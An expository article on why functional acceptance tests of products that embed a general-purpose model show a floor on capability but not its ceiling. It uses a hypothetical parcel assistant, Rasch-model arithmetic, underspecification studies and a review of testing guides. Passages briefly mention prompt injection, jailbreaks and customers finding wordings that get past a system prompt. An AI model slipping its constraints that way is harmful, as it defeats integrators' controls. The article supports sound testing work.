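# Why functional acceptance testing misses the capability level of embedded AI

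## What an acceptance test checks, and what an AI feature contains

An *acceptance test* checks, before release or purchase, whether a system meets its agreed requirements. Software buyers and product teams have used such tests for decades, and now use them on products that contain a general-purpose AI model, such as a customer-service chat or a tool that summarises contracts. The model inside such a product is the *embedded model*, and the organisation that builds someone else's model into its own product is the *integrator*.

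Integrators usually approve a feature by checking that it does its job. A pass shows that the embedded model is capable enough for that job, but not how much more the model can do or what keeps it to its task. This is partly because of how testers write their cases and partly because of what an AI feature contains.

An imaginary parcel company builds a delivery assistant for its website on a leading general-purpose model, which it reaches over the internet and pays for by use. Customers can type anything into a chat box. The assistant is meant to track parcels, rebook missed deliveries, and settle refunds for lost or damaged parcels. The company's testers have written 100 acceptance cases, with 40 on tracking, 30 on redelivery and 30 on refunds.

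### From a requirement to a test case

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) writes the syllabuses for a number of software testers' certificates. Its *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines acceptance criteria as those a component or system "must satisfy in order to be accepted" by a user, a customer or another authorised body. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019), a course on acceptance testing, is stricter. It ties each criterion to a particular requirement and defines it as a measurable statement that is either true or false. An *acceptance criterion* is therefore a stated condition, with a threshold, that the system must meet before anyone approves it.

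Suppose the parcel company requires that customers be able to rearrange a missed delivery. One criterion might be that a customer can pick any working day in the coming week and that the booking reaches the depot's schedule within a minute. The tester then writes cases, often in a fixed pattern of Given, When and Then, such as "Given a parcel that the driver could not leave on Monday, when the customer asks for Thursday, then the depot's schedule shows that parcel on Thursday's round." The tester has to look at the schedule itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the similar example of a flight-booking assistant, which may reply that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

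Testers can't try every date and every phrasing, so they divide the possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and test one member of each. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the general syllabus, teaches this technique as equivalence partitioning. For the redelivery date, the groups might be working days within the week, Sundays, days too far ahead and days already past. Only the working days are valid, but the tester tries the others too, to check that the system rejects them. The tester also records which requirement each test case belongs to. A manager can use that record to find requirements that have no test, but not to find functions that have no requirement.

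Cases like these are *functional tests*, which check that the system gives the required result for an input its specification covers. ISTQB distinguishes functional testing, which concerns what a system should do, from non-functional testing, which concerns how well it behaves, such as its speed or security. An acceptance test can include both kinds, and the ISTQB course on acceptance testing recommends criteria for both. A company can therefore use an acceptance test to check what its AI feature should *not* do. The problem arises when the test contains little besides functional tests.

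AI changes one part of this routine because a language model may give different answers to the same message, so a tester learns little from a single result. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) advises that criteria for AI systems often need to be statistical or threshold-based, and gives the example of 95% accuracy for an image-recognition system. Following this advice, the parcel company will approve the assistant if at least 95 of the 100 cases pass.

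### The parts of an AI feature

Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system, but it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The parcel assistant has six parts.

| Part | What it does in the parcel assistant | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded model | Reads the customer's message, writes the reply, decides when to call a tool | An AI developer |
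| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions before any user input | The integrator, or a platform that drafts it |
| Retrieved documents | Add passages from the refund policy or the depot's opening hours | The integrator |
| Tools | Look up a parcel, book a redelivery, issue a refund | The integrator, or a platform with ready-made plug-ins |
| Filters | Block certain messages on the way in or out | The AI developer, the integrator or another vendor |
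| Interface | Shows the chat box on the website | The integrator |

In retrieval, software searches the company's documents for passages relevant to the customer's message and adds them to the prompt. ISTQB notes that this doesn't change the model itself.

A feature that uses tools has *permissions*, which are its rights to read data, call a tool or change something. A *constraint* is anything that keeps the feature to its task, such as limited permissions, instructions, filters, and fixed input or output formats. Constraints differ in whether they depend on the model's behaviour. If the refund software rejects every payment above €50, no wording in the chat can get past the limit, but a line in the system prompt telling the model to offer no more than €50 works only as long as the model follows it.

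The integrator may write little of this. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a security study that tested 199 published applications, describes two ways of building such applications. Some developers write their own prompts and program logic, connect to a model through a programming interface, and sometimes train it further. Others use a platform such as OpenAI's GPTs or Coze, where a short description can be enough to produce a working application and developers choose knowledge files and plug-ins from a menu. On GPTs, web search and image generation come preconfigured, so a developer who wanted a recipe helper may end up publishing an image generator as well.

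### From writing functions to restricting them

Before language models, the parcel company would have offered redelivery through a web form with a box for the tracking number, a calendar and a button. Programmers wrote the function behind each of them, and the form rejected any input that did not fit. It could not translate a letter into Polish, because nobody had written code for translation.

An embedded model comes with its functions already built in. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform competently "a wide range of distinct tasks", and calls a company that integrates a model into a system a "downstream provider". The parcel company's model can translate into Polish before the company writes any code. Zhang and colleagues describe the developer's role as changing "from a capability implementer to a capability restrictor". The developer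 now has to bring out the ability that the feature needs and restrict the rest.

Their formal definition has two conditions. Let *T* be the set of tasks the application is for, and let *C* be the constraints the developer adds to a base model *M*. For a task in *T*, the probability that the constrained model completes it is above zero. For a task outside *T*, the probability should go to zero, and the application should treat the request as out of bounds. An acceptance test checks the first condition, but requires a probability far above zero; the parcel company wants 95 in 100. The second condition goes untested unless somebody writes a test for it.

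Older software also relies on components that do more than a product needs, such as databases and code libraries, and programmers have always had to limit access to them. But a database comes with a manual that lists its functions, and a reviewer can find unrequested functions in ordinary code by reading it or by measuring which lines the tests never ran. According to ISTQB, a strength of such structure-based testing is that it takes the whole implementation into account, even where the specification is vague. An embedded model has no line of code for translation that a reviewer could find. It may have billions of parameters, which are difficult for people to interpret, according to the ISTQB syllabus on AI, and an integrator who only rents access to the model usually cannot see them.

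### Working, reliable, capable, constrained

A manager who says an AI feature "is good" can mean several things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

Functional tests are best at finding out whether the feature works. The AI Act calls this performance, which Article 3 defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Abilities beyond that purpose don't count, so an assistant that books redeliveries and could also write software has the same performance as one that can only book redeliveries.

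*Reliability* concerns how steadily the feature works. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide it into consistency, robustness to disturbances such as a tool that times out, predictability, and safety, meaning limits on how bad a failure can get. One of the paper's measures scores how little a task's result varies over many runs, regardless of whether the runs succeed. The score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A refund case that succeeds on every run scores 1, and so does one that fails on every run. A case that succeeds on nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

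A model's *capability level* is how difficult and varied the tasks are that it can complete when someone prompts it well and gives it suitable tools. Measuring it takes *elicitation*, the effort evaluators make to get the model's best performance. *Surplus capability* is whatever the embedded model can do beyond what the feature needs. More capability does not automatically bring more reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had yielded only small improvements in reliability across the 15 models they tested, and they point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its range.

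Out-of-scope requests test how well the feature is *constrained*. An *out-of-scope request* is one that falls outside the feature's stated purpose, whether or not it is harmful, such as asking the delivery assistant for help with French homework. Researchers define this property differently. Rabanser and colleagues treat compliance with predefined constraints, such as not exposing personal data, as part of safety, which they include in reliability. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare but catastrophic violations. Unless the predefined constraints include a rule about scope, an assistant could score perfectly on compliance and still help with the homework.

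It also matters what is being evaluated. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) separates model-level evaluation, which measures what a model can do, mainly with standard sets of tasks called benchmarks, from product-level evaluation, which covers the model, interface and workflow in their context of use. The parcel company's acceptance test is a product-level evaluation, so a pass is a result for the whole system. When the assistant correctly reports where a parcel is, the lookup tool may be mainly responsible. Anthropic similarly observes that evaluating an agent, a model that acts through tools, means evaluating the model and its surrounding software together. A benchmark score doesn't measure how the model performs in the parcel company's product, because the benchmark was run without the company's system prompt or tools.

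van der Maden and colleagues further distinguish the quality that an evaluator cares about, which they call the construct, from the way of measuring it and from the threshold that counts as good enough. For the parcel company the construct is correct handling of delivery questions, the measure is the share of cases passed, and the threshold is 95. Raising the threshold to 99 would give the company more confidence about deliveries. It would still be measuring the same construct, and would learn nothing more about surplus capability.

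### What the 100 cases cover

The tracking cases include parcels in transit, parcels waiting at customs, mistyped tracking numbers and a correct number in the middle of an angry message. The redelivery cases cover permitted dates, Sundays and customers who change their minds. The refund cases test whether the assistant pays for a broken vase when the customer attaches a photo and declines a claim that arrives months late. Suppose the assistant passes all 100 of these carefully designed tests.

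Those messages are all about parcels. None contains a request for a Python script or a translation of a tenancy agreement, so the company has no record of what the assistant would do with one. The cases don't get harder until the model fails, as they would in a test of capability level. Nobody has checked whether the lookup tool would reveal a stranger's address. The system prompt and filters were active throughout, but no case tested them, so the company cannot tell whether they kept the assistant on deliveries or whether it stayed on that subject only because no message raised another.

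The textbook method can cover the missing cases. ISTQB's description of a failure includes a system doing "something it shouldn't", and equivalence partitioning includes invalid inputs. But teams differ over what "invalid" means. Some take it to mean input that the system should ignore or reject, others input for which the specification defines no processing. The difference hardly matters for a calendar field, because the invalid dates fall into three or four groups. For a chat box, the inputs outside the specification include almost anything else a person might ask for, and a general-purpose model can attempt much of it. The parcel company's specification lacks a sentence such as "the assistant declines requests unrelated to deliveries", which would turn an out-of-scope request into an ordinary functional test with an expected result.

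## Why passing tests sets a minimum for capability and no maximum

The parcel company has 100 passes. What they prove about the embedded model follows from four premises.

1. Testers derive each acceptance case from a requirement.
2. Each requirement states something the feature must do.
3. When the feature passes a case, the embedded model, with its tools and instructions, can do at least what that case asks.
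4. Far more capable models can do it as well.

Passing the test suite rules out models that are too weak for the job but not models that are too strong, because the suite has no test that a model would fail for being too capable. Two models of very different capability can therefore both pass, and the company can't tell from the result which one it is running.

A stronger model sometimes fails where a weaker one passes. It may treat an honest refund claim as suspicious, or bury the delivery date in a long reply. But passing the tests sets no maximum for capability as long as some much stronger models also pass. An integrator who moves a feature to a newer model and reruns the old tests is counting on the newer model to pass them.

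The minimum also covers fewer cases than it seems to. In *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents designed hardware for running language models. The agents could debug their designs against public tests, and the team then graded the finished designs on tests the agents had never seen. In all, 148 designs passed every public test but failed the final grading. The team also retested 69 designs that had passed both, using new sequences and conditions, and 45 failed. One reason is that such hardware stores values for later use, so a design can produce the right word now but save a wrong value that makes a word wrong several steps later. For the parcel company, 100 passes show that the assistant can handle those 100 messages and others sufficiently like them.

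### The ceiling effect

A school exam on which everyone gets full marks can't show who is best. This is a ceiling effect, and a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows how large it can get. The formula gives the probability *P* that someone of ability θ passes an item of difficulty *b*:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. When they are equal, *P* is 50%, and each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7.

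Suppose every parcel case has a difficulty of −2, and the company is choosing between a model with an ability of 2 and one with an ability of 6. A hard task that no delivery customer needs, such as finding a subtle bug in a large program, might have a difficulty of 4.

| Task | Model with θ = 2 | Model with θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel case (b = −2) | passes 98.2% | passes 99.97% |
| Hard task (b = 4) | passes about 12% | passes about 88% |

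On the 100 parcel cases, the weaker model will pass 98 on average and the stronger one practically all. If the cases are independent, the weaker model reaches the company's threshold of 95 in about 99 out of 100 runs of the suite. If the company raised the threshold to 99, the weaker model would fail slightly more often than it passed, while the stronger model would still pass almost every time.

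A perfect score is somewhat more informative, since the weaker model gets one on about 16% of runs and the stronger model on about 97%. But a model with an ability of 10 gets one on 99.9% of runs, so a perfect score hardly helps to distinguish an ability of 6 from an ability of 10.

In the Rasch model, the information that a test case gives about a model's ability is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that the model passes. This peaks at 0.25, when the case's difficulty equals the model's ability. A parcel case gives about 0.018 for the weaker model and 0.0003 for the stronger. Ten of the hard tasks would separate the two much better than all 100 parcel cases, because the weaker model would pass about one and the stronger about nine. But a tester working from the requirements for a delivery assistant would have no reason to write those tasks.

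These abilities and difficulties are invented, and the formula puts all ability on a single scale, but a real model may be much better at programming than at reading timetables. Real features also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If the lookup tool times out on 2% of requests, both models fail about two cases in 100 for that reason, and this noise makes the small difference between them even harder to see.

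### Inputs that nobody expected

Testers could try to improve the suite by making it more like real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that tests of AI systems must do this, and gives the example of a system that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so its measured accuracy is 94% on a set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and 86% on the opposite mix. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about 3 to 4, so accuracy for a German customer would be 90.7%. To predict that figure, testers have to sample or weight their pictures to match the proportions in real use.

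Testing inputs in proportion to their expected use is the right way to find out how often a feature will work for its customers. The score is an average weighted by each group's share of expected use. If the parcel company expects 40% of messages to be about tracking, 30% about redelivery and 30% about refunds, its 100 cases already match those shares. French homework has an expected share of zero, so the score would be the same whether the assistant could help with it every time or never.

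Testing on a sample of real chats instead of expected ones helps only a little. If one message in 2,000 is off-topic, a random sample of 100 messages will contain none of them about 95% of the time. The share of off-topic messages can also change after release, for example when somebody posts on a forum that the delivery chat writes free Python code. Attackers also don't choose their messages at random. Wiesbrock suggests that one misclassification in 10,000 may well be good enough. That is reasonable for pictures of pets, but a company might not accept one message in 10,000 revealing a stranger's address.

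A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a model's output for inputs inside this domain intended behaviour, and its output for inputs outside it unintended behaviour. By these definitions, a test suite that samples only from the domain tests no unintended behaviour.

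### Systems that agree on every test

Two systems can give the same results on every test and still differ elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call this *underspecification*. In the best-known account, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples the developers set aside before training. The procedure can't distinguish between these models, so which one it returns depends on arbitrary details.

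Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, and only that difference can be estimated from the early data. If it is 0.3 per day, *β* = 1.3 with *D* = 1 fits the data, and so does *β* = 0.4 with *D* = 10. The two forecasts match for the first weeks, but at the peak about 3% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and about 40% under the second. More early data of the same kind would not show which pair is right.

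D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 50 were right about 75.9% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures. The spread increased less on photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings, where it was only about twice that of the standard test.

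*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) shows the same problem in an actual acceptance procedure. The study treated 16 language models like engineering offices. Each worked as an agent with a simulator. It received a description of a device and a set of measurements, and had to deliver a simulation in the modelling language Modelica, built from standard components such as springs, coils and batteries. Three of the devices were textbook systems, and the other two were a battery-driven drive train and a real switching magnet.

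Frochte and Schmidt graded the deliveries in separate layers. They checked whether a simulation used only permitted components, had the right fitted values, behaved like the device and, where the device contained an electric motor, conserved energy. An expert also read seven of the magnet simulations to judge whether engineers could reuse them. For the first four devices, the behaviour check allowed an error of at most √2 times the measurement noise in every experiment supplied with the task, which means a systematic error no larger than the noise.

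The drive train simulations that passed used at least eight different arrangements of components and two different physical explanations of how the machine loses energy. In one, resistance grows with speed, and in the other it is constant. Both kinds passed the check because the machine's speed after run-up stayed within 15% of the average in every experiment.

One delivered motor model described a machine that creates energy. Over the first experiment, it drew 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. Yet its error never exceeded 1.03 times the noise, and it also passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. In a motor of this kind, a single constant links speed to voltage and current to torque. The agent had fitted this constant as two separate numbers, and wrong values for the battery and the resistance cancelled the resulting error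 exactly in everything the tests measured. More measurements of the same kind could not have exposed the mistake, but comparing power in with power out exposed it in one simulation.

The passing simulations also diverged once the inputs left the tested range. When Frochte and Schmidt tripled the size of the inputs for the textbook motor, the simulations' worst errors ranged from 1.03 to 6.28 times the noise.

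The energy-creating machine was one case among 68 simulations with a motor, so the study shows that such a failure can pass a behaviour test but not how often this happens. The delivery's battery also broke the rule on permitted components, and a full acceptance would have rejected the delivery for that. Frochte and Schmidt point out that a permitted battery would leave the equations unchanged, and the delivery would then fail only the energy check.

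Both studies looked at how systems perform their own job under conditions that the tests left out, so they did not measure surplus capability. For an embedded general-purpose model, the tests also leave out entirely different jobs, so two models can differ in more ways. The parcel company could replace its model with one that is much better at finding security holes in software, and all 100 results could stay the same.

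### Unintended functions in ordinary software

Ordinary programs also do things that nobody asked for, and security researchers have long complained that tests miss them. In *Testing for Software Security*, Thompson and Whittaker (2002) draw two overlapping circles, one for a program's specified behaviour and one for its actual behaviour. Testers are good at finding specified behaviour that is missing from the program, but security flaws tend to be additional behaviour that correct output hides. Their example is a media player that plays every file perfectly but writes an unencrypted copy to temporary storage, where pirates can get it. In *Why security testing is hard*, Thompson (2003) likewise argues that testing in general readily detects when a program fails at its job but misses other things the program does along the way.

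*Red-Team Application Security Testing* describes a similar flaw in which software for sending mail wrote data to unprotected storage. Testers had probably composed and sent messages with it thousands of times without noticing. *Testing*, a paper on where security fails, gives a deliberate example, in which a saboteur adds a function that stays inactive until the input contains a phrase such as "attack at dawn".

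Conventional software can also do things its tests don't cover, but programmers can narrow that gap with structural coverage analysis, which records which parts of the code the tests ran. Aviation uses this analysis most rigorously. DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept as the standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to write tests from the requirements and then analyse their coverage. According to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, code that never ran indicates either that the requirements are incomplete or that the software has behaviour beyond them.

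*Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), a Boeing study for the FAA, explains why the earlier version of the standard called for two kinds of analysis. Checking the tests against the requirements will generally reveal a function that was specified but never implemented, but not one that was implemented but never specified. Structural coverage analysis will generally reveal the second kind but not the first.

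NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software handbook, lists four possible explanations for code that the tests never reached:

- The code does something essential, and nobody wrote the requirement.
- The requirement exists, and nobody wrote the test.
- The code is left over, and the software doesn't need it.
- The code belongs to another configuration of the system.

Each explanation requires the project manager to act. Suppose the parcel company's old web form contains a forgotten page that exports every booking to a spreadsheet. Every redelivery test would pass without opening that page. The coverage report would list the page's lines of code as never executed, and somebody would have to explain them.

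Coverage analysis would probably expose the saboteur's function, because no ordinary test contains the trigger phrase, but it would miss the media player's extra copy, because the code that writes the copy runs every time a file plays. NASA also warns that a test can execute a line without checking it in every situation. Still, coverage analysis gives engineers a finite list of unexplained code to work through.

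### Why a neural network yields no such list

The method relies on different functions having different code. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every neuron in a neural network is active to some degree on every input, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage. The first tracking question in the parcel company's suite would be enough. Engineers also cannot link the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, to particular requirements.

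*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) traces the problem to what counts as source code. A neural network's nearest equivalents to source code are its training process and weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. The parcel company's case is more extreme because the developer finished training the model before the company wrote any requirements.

Some proposed substitutes for code coverage measure how many neurons, or which combinations of neurons, a test suite activates strongly. Wiesbrock accepts that such measures can point to systematic errors, but says they don't show whether the system is valid for its use. They also can't expose unrequested functions the way code coverage exposes the forgotten export page, because a weakly active neuron isn't a separate function that somebody could read and delete.

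Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of test cases, has had some success. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. But it judges the method impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and notes that a verifier needs full access to the weights, which commercial developers rarely give. A proof also requires someone to state in advance what the network must never do.

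EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324, a planned standard for aircraft and ground equipment that contain AI, as still under development. In the meantime, the FAA works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreement between the FAA and Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins had to describe the network's operational design domain, its training data and its test results. More generally, the FAA wants data that cover the whole range of valid inputs. This is workable for a small network with one advisory task, but the parcel company couldn't collect data that cover every input to a chat box, which accepts any text.

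### Do negative tests close the gap?

A tester could reply that good suites already contain *negative tests*, which check that something does not happen. The parcel company could test that the assistant never reveals another customer's address, never pays out more than €50 and never recommends a competitor. One premise of the argument is that the company's requirements state only what the feature must do, and these tests would make that premise false.

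These tests are worth having, but they cover only the prohibitions that somebody listed. In their study, Frochte and Schmidt fixed the behaviour threshold and the rules on components before grading any delivery. They added the energy check later, after a delivery raised a question that the existing checks didn't answer. Their original list had omitted conservation of energy, one of the most basic rules in physics.

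Security testers can search beyond a list of tests, for example by fuzzing, which *Secure Software Needs Careful Testing* (Thompson, 2009) describes as attacking software with random data in search of unexpected responses. Fuzzing works well when the failure is obvious, such as a crash. But a fluent Polish translation of a tenancy agreement doesn't look like a malfunction, so the tester can count it as a failure only if a requirement says the assistant should not translate tenancy agreements.

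A general rule that the assistant must decline requests unrelated to deliveries would cover requests that nobody thought to list, but it is hard to choose which ones to test. Equivalence partitioning works for a calendar field because one comparison in the code rejects every past date. Nothing comparable guarantees that an assistant that declines French homework will also decline to write a Python script, or that it will still decline the homework when the customer claims to need it for a customs form. The company has to measure how often the assistant declines across many kinds of request, and the number of requests needed depends on the failure rate the company will tolerate.

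The objection succeeds for some prohibitions. When the refund software itself enforces the €50 limit, a tester can try €50.01 and an engineer can read the line of code that checks the amount. The limit then holds for every model the company might install. Replacing the chat box with a menu of fixed choices would have a similar effect, because it would leave few inputs to test.

But negative tests measure how well the assistant is constrained, so even a perfect record on them would leave the model's capability level unknown. When the assistant declines to write a Python script, the tester sees the same refusal whether or not the model could have written it. The company would find out only if the constraint failed, for instance after an employee shortened the system prompt or a customer found a wording that got past it.

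## How AI features are tested today, in guidance and in practice

The parcel company's 100 cases are hypothetical, but the number is realistic. ASAPP, which makes an AI customer-service agent called GenerativeAgent, advises customers to test about 100 conversations per use case before launch. The parcel company has three use cases, so by that standard it should test about 300 conversations.

ASAPP advises testers to first read summaries of 100 real conversations to learn what customers typically ask. Testers then act out the expected scenarios as various customers, such as one whose airline has just cancelled a flight, and repeat some scenarios with small variations. In ASAPP's worked example, a customer asks about a flight, and the agent should request a confirmation number and last name, call the right tool, and report what the tool returns. ASAPP calls this the "happy path", where nothing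 goes wrong, and also suggests testing other paths, such as when the customer has no confirmation number.

All of these customers want help with a flight. The stated objective is that the agent makes no mistakes "given expected inputs", so a tester could follow the advice exactly and never send an off-topic message.

### What published guidance asks for

Some other guides cover more. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing* is part of a framework for financial institutions that use AI. Microsoft publishes advice for companies that build AI systems on Azure, its cloud service. GitLab, which runs a software development platform, wrote *Testing AI features* for its own developers.

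| Guide | In-scope function | Out-of-scope behaviour | Capability level | Permissions | Retest after a model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINOS | Yes | Partly: invalid inputs, prompt injection | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Yes | Partly: task adherence, jailbreaks, red teaming | No | Yes | Yes |
| GitLab | Yes | Partly: a few negative tests, exploratory testing | No | No | Partly: a few tests run continuously on the live service |
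| ASAPP | Yes | No: variations on expected requests | No | No | Not mentioned |

None of the four covers how much more the model can do than the feature needs. Microsoft comes closest, because it separates *evaluation*, in which developers compare models and settings to find the best, from *testing*, in which they check the whole system. But developers compare the models and settings on a "golden dataset" of trusted questions and answers from the feature's own field, so the results rank the models only on that job.

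The tests for unwanted behaviour mostly cover attacks. FINOS wants the test suite for a document-answering chat to include *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that the model may follow as if it were an instruction. Microsoft advises developers to always test for *jailbreaks*, attempts to talk a model out of its rules. A customer who asks the parcel company's assistant for help with French homework isn't attacking it, so the company could run all of these tests and still not know how the assistant would respond.

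Microsoft also recommends evaluating task adherence, which measures whether the final output fits the assigned task and the agent's earlier reasoning. This would catch an assistant that started on a refund and then switched to something unrelated. But it would miss the homework translation if the evaluator counts the user's latest request as the assigned task, because a correct translation fulfills that request.

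The guidance is stronger on permissions. FINOS asks testers to verify that access follows the principle of *least privilege*, under which each user or program gets only the access it needs. Microsoft wants developers to test rigorously that users see only the documents they are allowed to see. Either test would lead the parcel company to check whether its lookup tool reveals a stranger's address, which none of its 100 cases checked.

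Microsoft also calls retesting the whole system after a change "non‑negotiable", and it counts the model as part of the system. But rerunning the old cases on a new model will show only whether the feature still works.

FINOS ends its procedure with a formal sign-off, in which the business owner and others approve the system and acknowledge the risks they have accepted. Those risks could include surplus capability, but only if somebody had measured or at least considered it.

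International standards are more general, so they don't fit the table. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) explains how to apply an existing family of software-testing standards to AI. Testers choose tests based on the system's risks, so an organisation that listed "customers use the assistant as a free general chatbot" as a risk would have a reason to test for it. Other documents in the series cover red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and systems that generate text from prompts. ISTQB extended its AI syllabus in 2026 to generative systems such as large language models. Its syllabuses cover testing methods, and the tester's organisation has to supply the requirements.

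Much of the advice for developers focuses on variation in AI output. The AI Alliance's *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications* addresses programmers used to software that gives the same answer every time. FINOS accepts a pass rate below 100% and tells testers to check that an answer contains certain information instead of comparing it word for word.

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into three layers: the ordinary code on the outside, the part that assembles prompts, and the model itself. Traditional tests apply directly to the outer code, need adapting for the prompts, and are not enough for the model.

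One of their adaptations concerns the scope of testing. Software can turn each test prompt into a point in a mathematical space where prompts with similar meanings lie close together, so the tester can check that the cases spread over many regions. The parcel company's 100 cases would probably form a few tight clusters, and the tester would see how much they leave out. Someone would still have to decide which empty regions are worth testing.

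### Tests that leave the model out

GitLab instructs its developers to "always mock third-party AI provider calls" in unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Mocking a call means replacing it with a stand-in that returns a prewritten reply. The developers mock the model as well when they test how components work together and how a feature behaves on screen. GitLab also has a mock mode for agents that work in several steps.

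The reasons are practical. Real models are slow, their providers have outages, and their answers vary. GitLab runs a few tests with real responses, but even in those it advises developers to check fixed elements, such as the chatbot's name, rather than the text the model writes.

A test that replaces the model with a mock gives the same result whichever model is installed, because it never runs the model. Suppose the parcel company's developers write a stand-in reply that requests a €40 refund, and check that the refund software pays €40. The check would pass whether the company had installed the weakest model on the market or the strongest. A large suite of such tests can pass without providing any evidence about the embedded model.

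Mocks are, however, a very good way to test constraints that are written in code. Developers can program the mock to request a €5,000 refund or another customer's address, and check that the software refuses. They don't have to find a message that leads a real model to make the request.

Besides testing with mocks, GitLab staff do exploratory testing before important milestones, using a feature without a script to find bugs "outside expected workflows". They also use the company's AI features in their own work. Someone might well discover by accident that a coding assistant also writes poetry, but the instructions set no threshold for what staff should find, so they don't have to treat the poem as a defect.

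### Statistical confidence in a pass rate

A pass rate from a small sample can be misleading even about the feature's own job. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a more careful calculation. They developed it partly because ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for AI systems, leaves users to choose their own measures and thresholds. It has four steps:

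1. The people responsible for the product set a specification limit, such as at least 70% correct.
2. Testers draw a sample that reflects real use. An expert names characteristics that could affect the results, such as region or type of transaction, and the testers sample at random within each group.
3. A computer draws 1,000 new samples from the test results, each as large as the original, and puts every result back after drawing it. This is called *bootstrapping*. The spread of the 1,000 averages gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true pass rate.
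4. The testers calculate a *capability index*:

C = (mean − limit) / (mean − lower end of the interval)

The index is above 1 if and only if the whole interval lies above the limit. Albertini and colleagues call an index below 1 unacceptable and one above 2 excellent.

The method was tried on a system that estimates free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms from photographs. The system was right on 35 of 42 images (about 83%), against a limit of 70%. With so few images, the interval was wide, from 71.43% to 92.86%. The index was (83.40 − 70) / (83.40 − 71.43), or about 1.12, so the system only just qualified, and monitoring in use was recommended.

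The word "capability" comes from quality control in manufacturing, where it describes how consistently a process meets its specification. A machine that fills flour bags is capable if practically every bag weighs enough. The word does not describe how difficult or varied a model's tasks can be, so a manager who reads "capability: excellent" in a test report could easily misunderstand it.

The index also depends on how many tests the company runs. If the parcel assistant passes 98 of 100 cases against a limit of 95%, the interval starts at 95% and the index is 1.0. If it passes 980 of 1,000, the interval starts at about 97.1% and the index is about 3.3. The second index is higher because the company has more evidence that the pass rate exceeds the limit, not because the assistant is better.

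The formula fails when all 100 cases pass. Every new sample drawn from them also has a pass rate of 100%, so the interval has zero width and calculating the index requires dividing by zero. The parcel company would need another method to estimate how often the feature might still fail.

Four AI practitioners reviewed the method and liked it, although two of them had supplied the systems for the trial. One of the four doubted that people can always state a threshold for an abstract problem. An integrator could use the same calculation for other properties, such as the share of off-topic requests that an assistant declines.

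### How product teams evaluate

The broadest evidence on what teams do in practice with AI agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. They also collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot.

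Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation and that 75% of teams don't use formal benchmarks. Both figures come from fewer respondents than the size of the survey suggests. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose several. Of these, 74% chose human review, 52% a second model that grades the first, and 42% fixed rules. Human review was the most common method, but the answers don't show how much each team relied on it.

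The 75% refers to 15 of the 20 interviewed teams. These 15 had no set of tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different users. The other five had built their own benchmarks, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

Human reviewers in these teams check whether an agent's output is correct. In one company, engineers approve each action that an agent recommends for a faulty system. An expert who does this every day learns a lot about how well the agent diagnoses faults, but very little about whether it could write a novel, because nobody asks it to.

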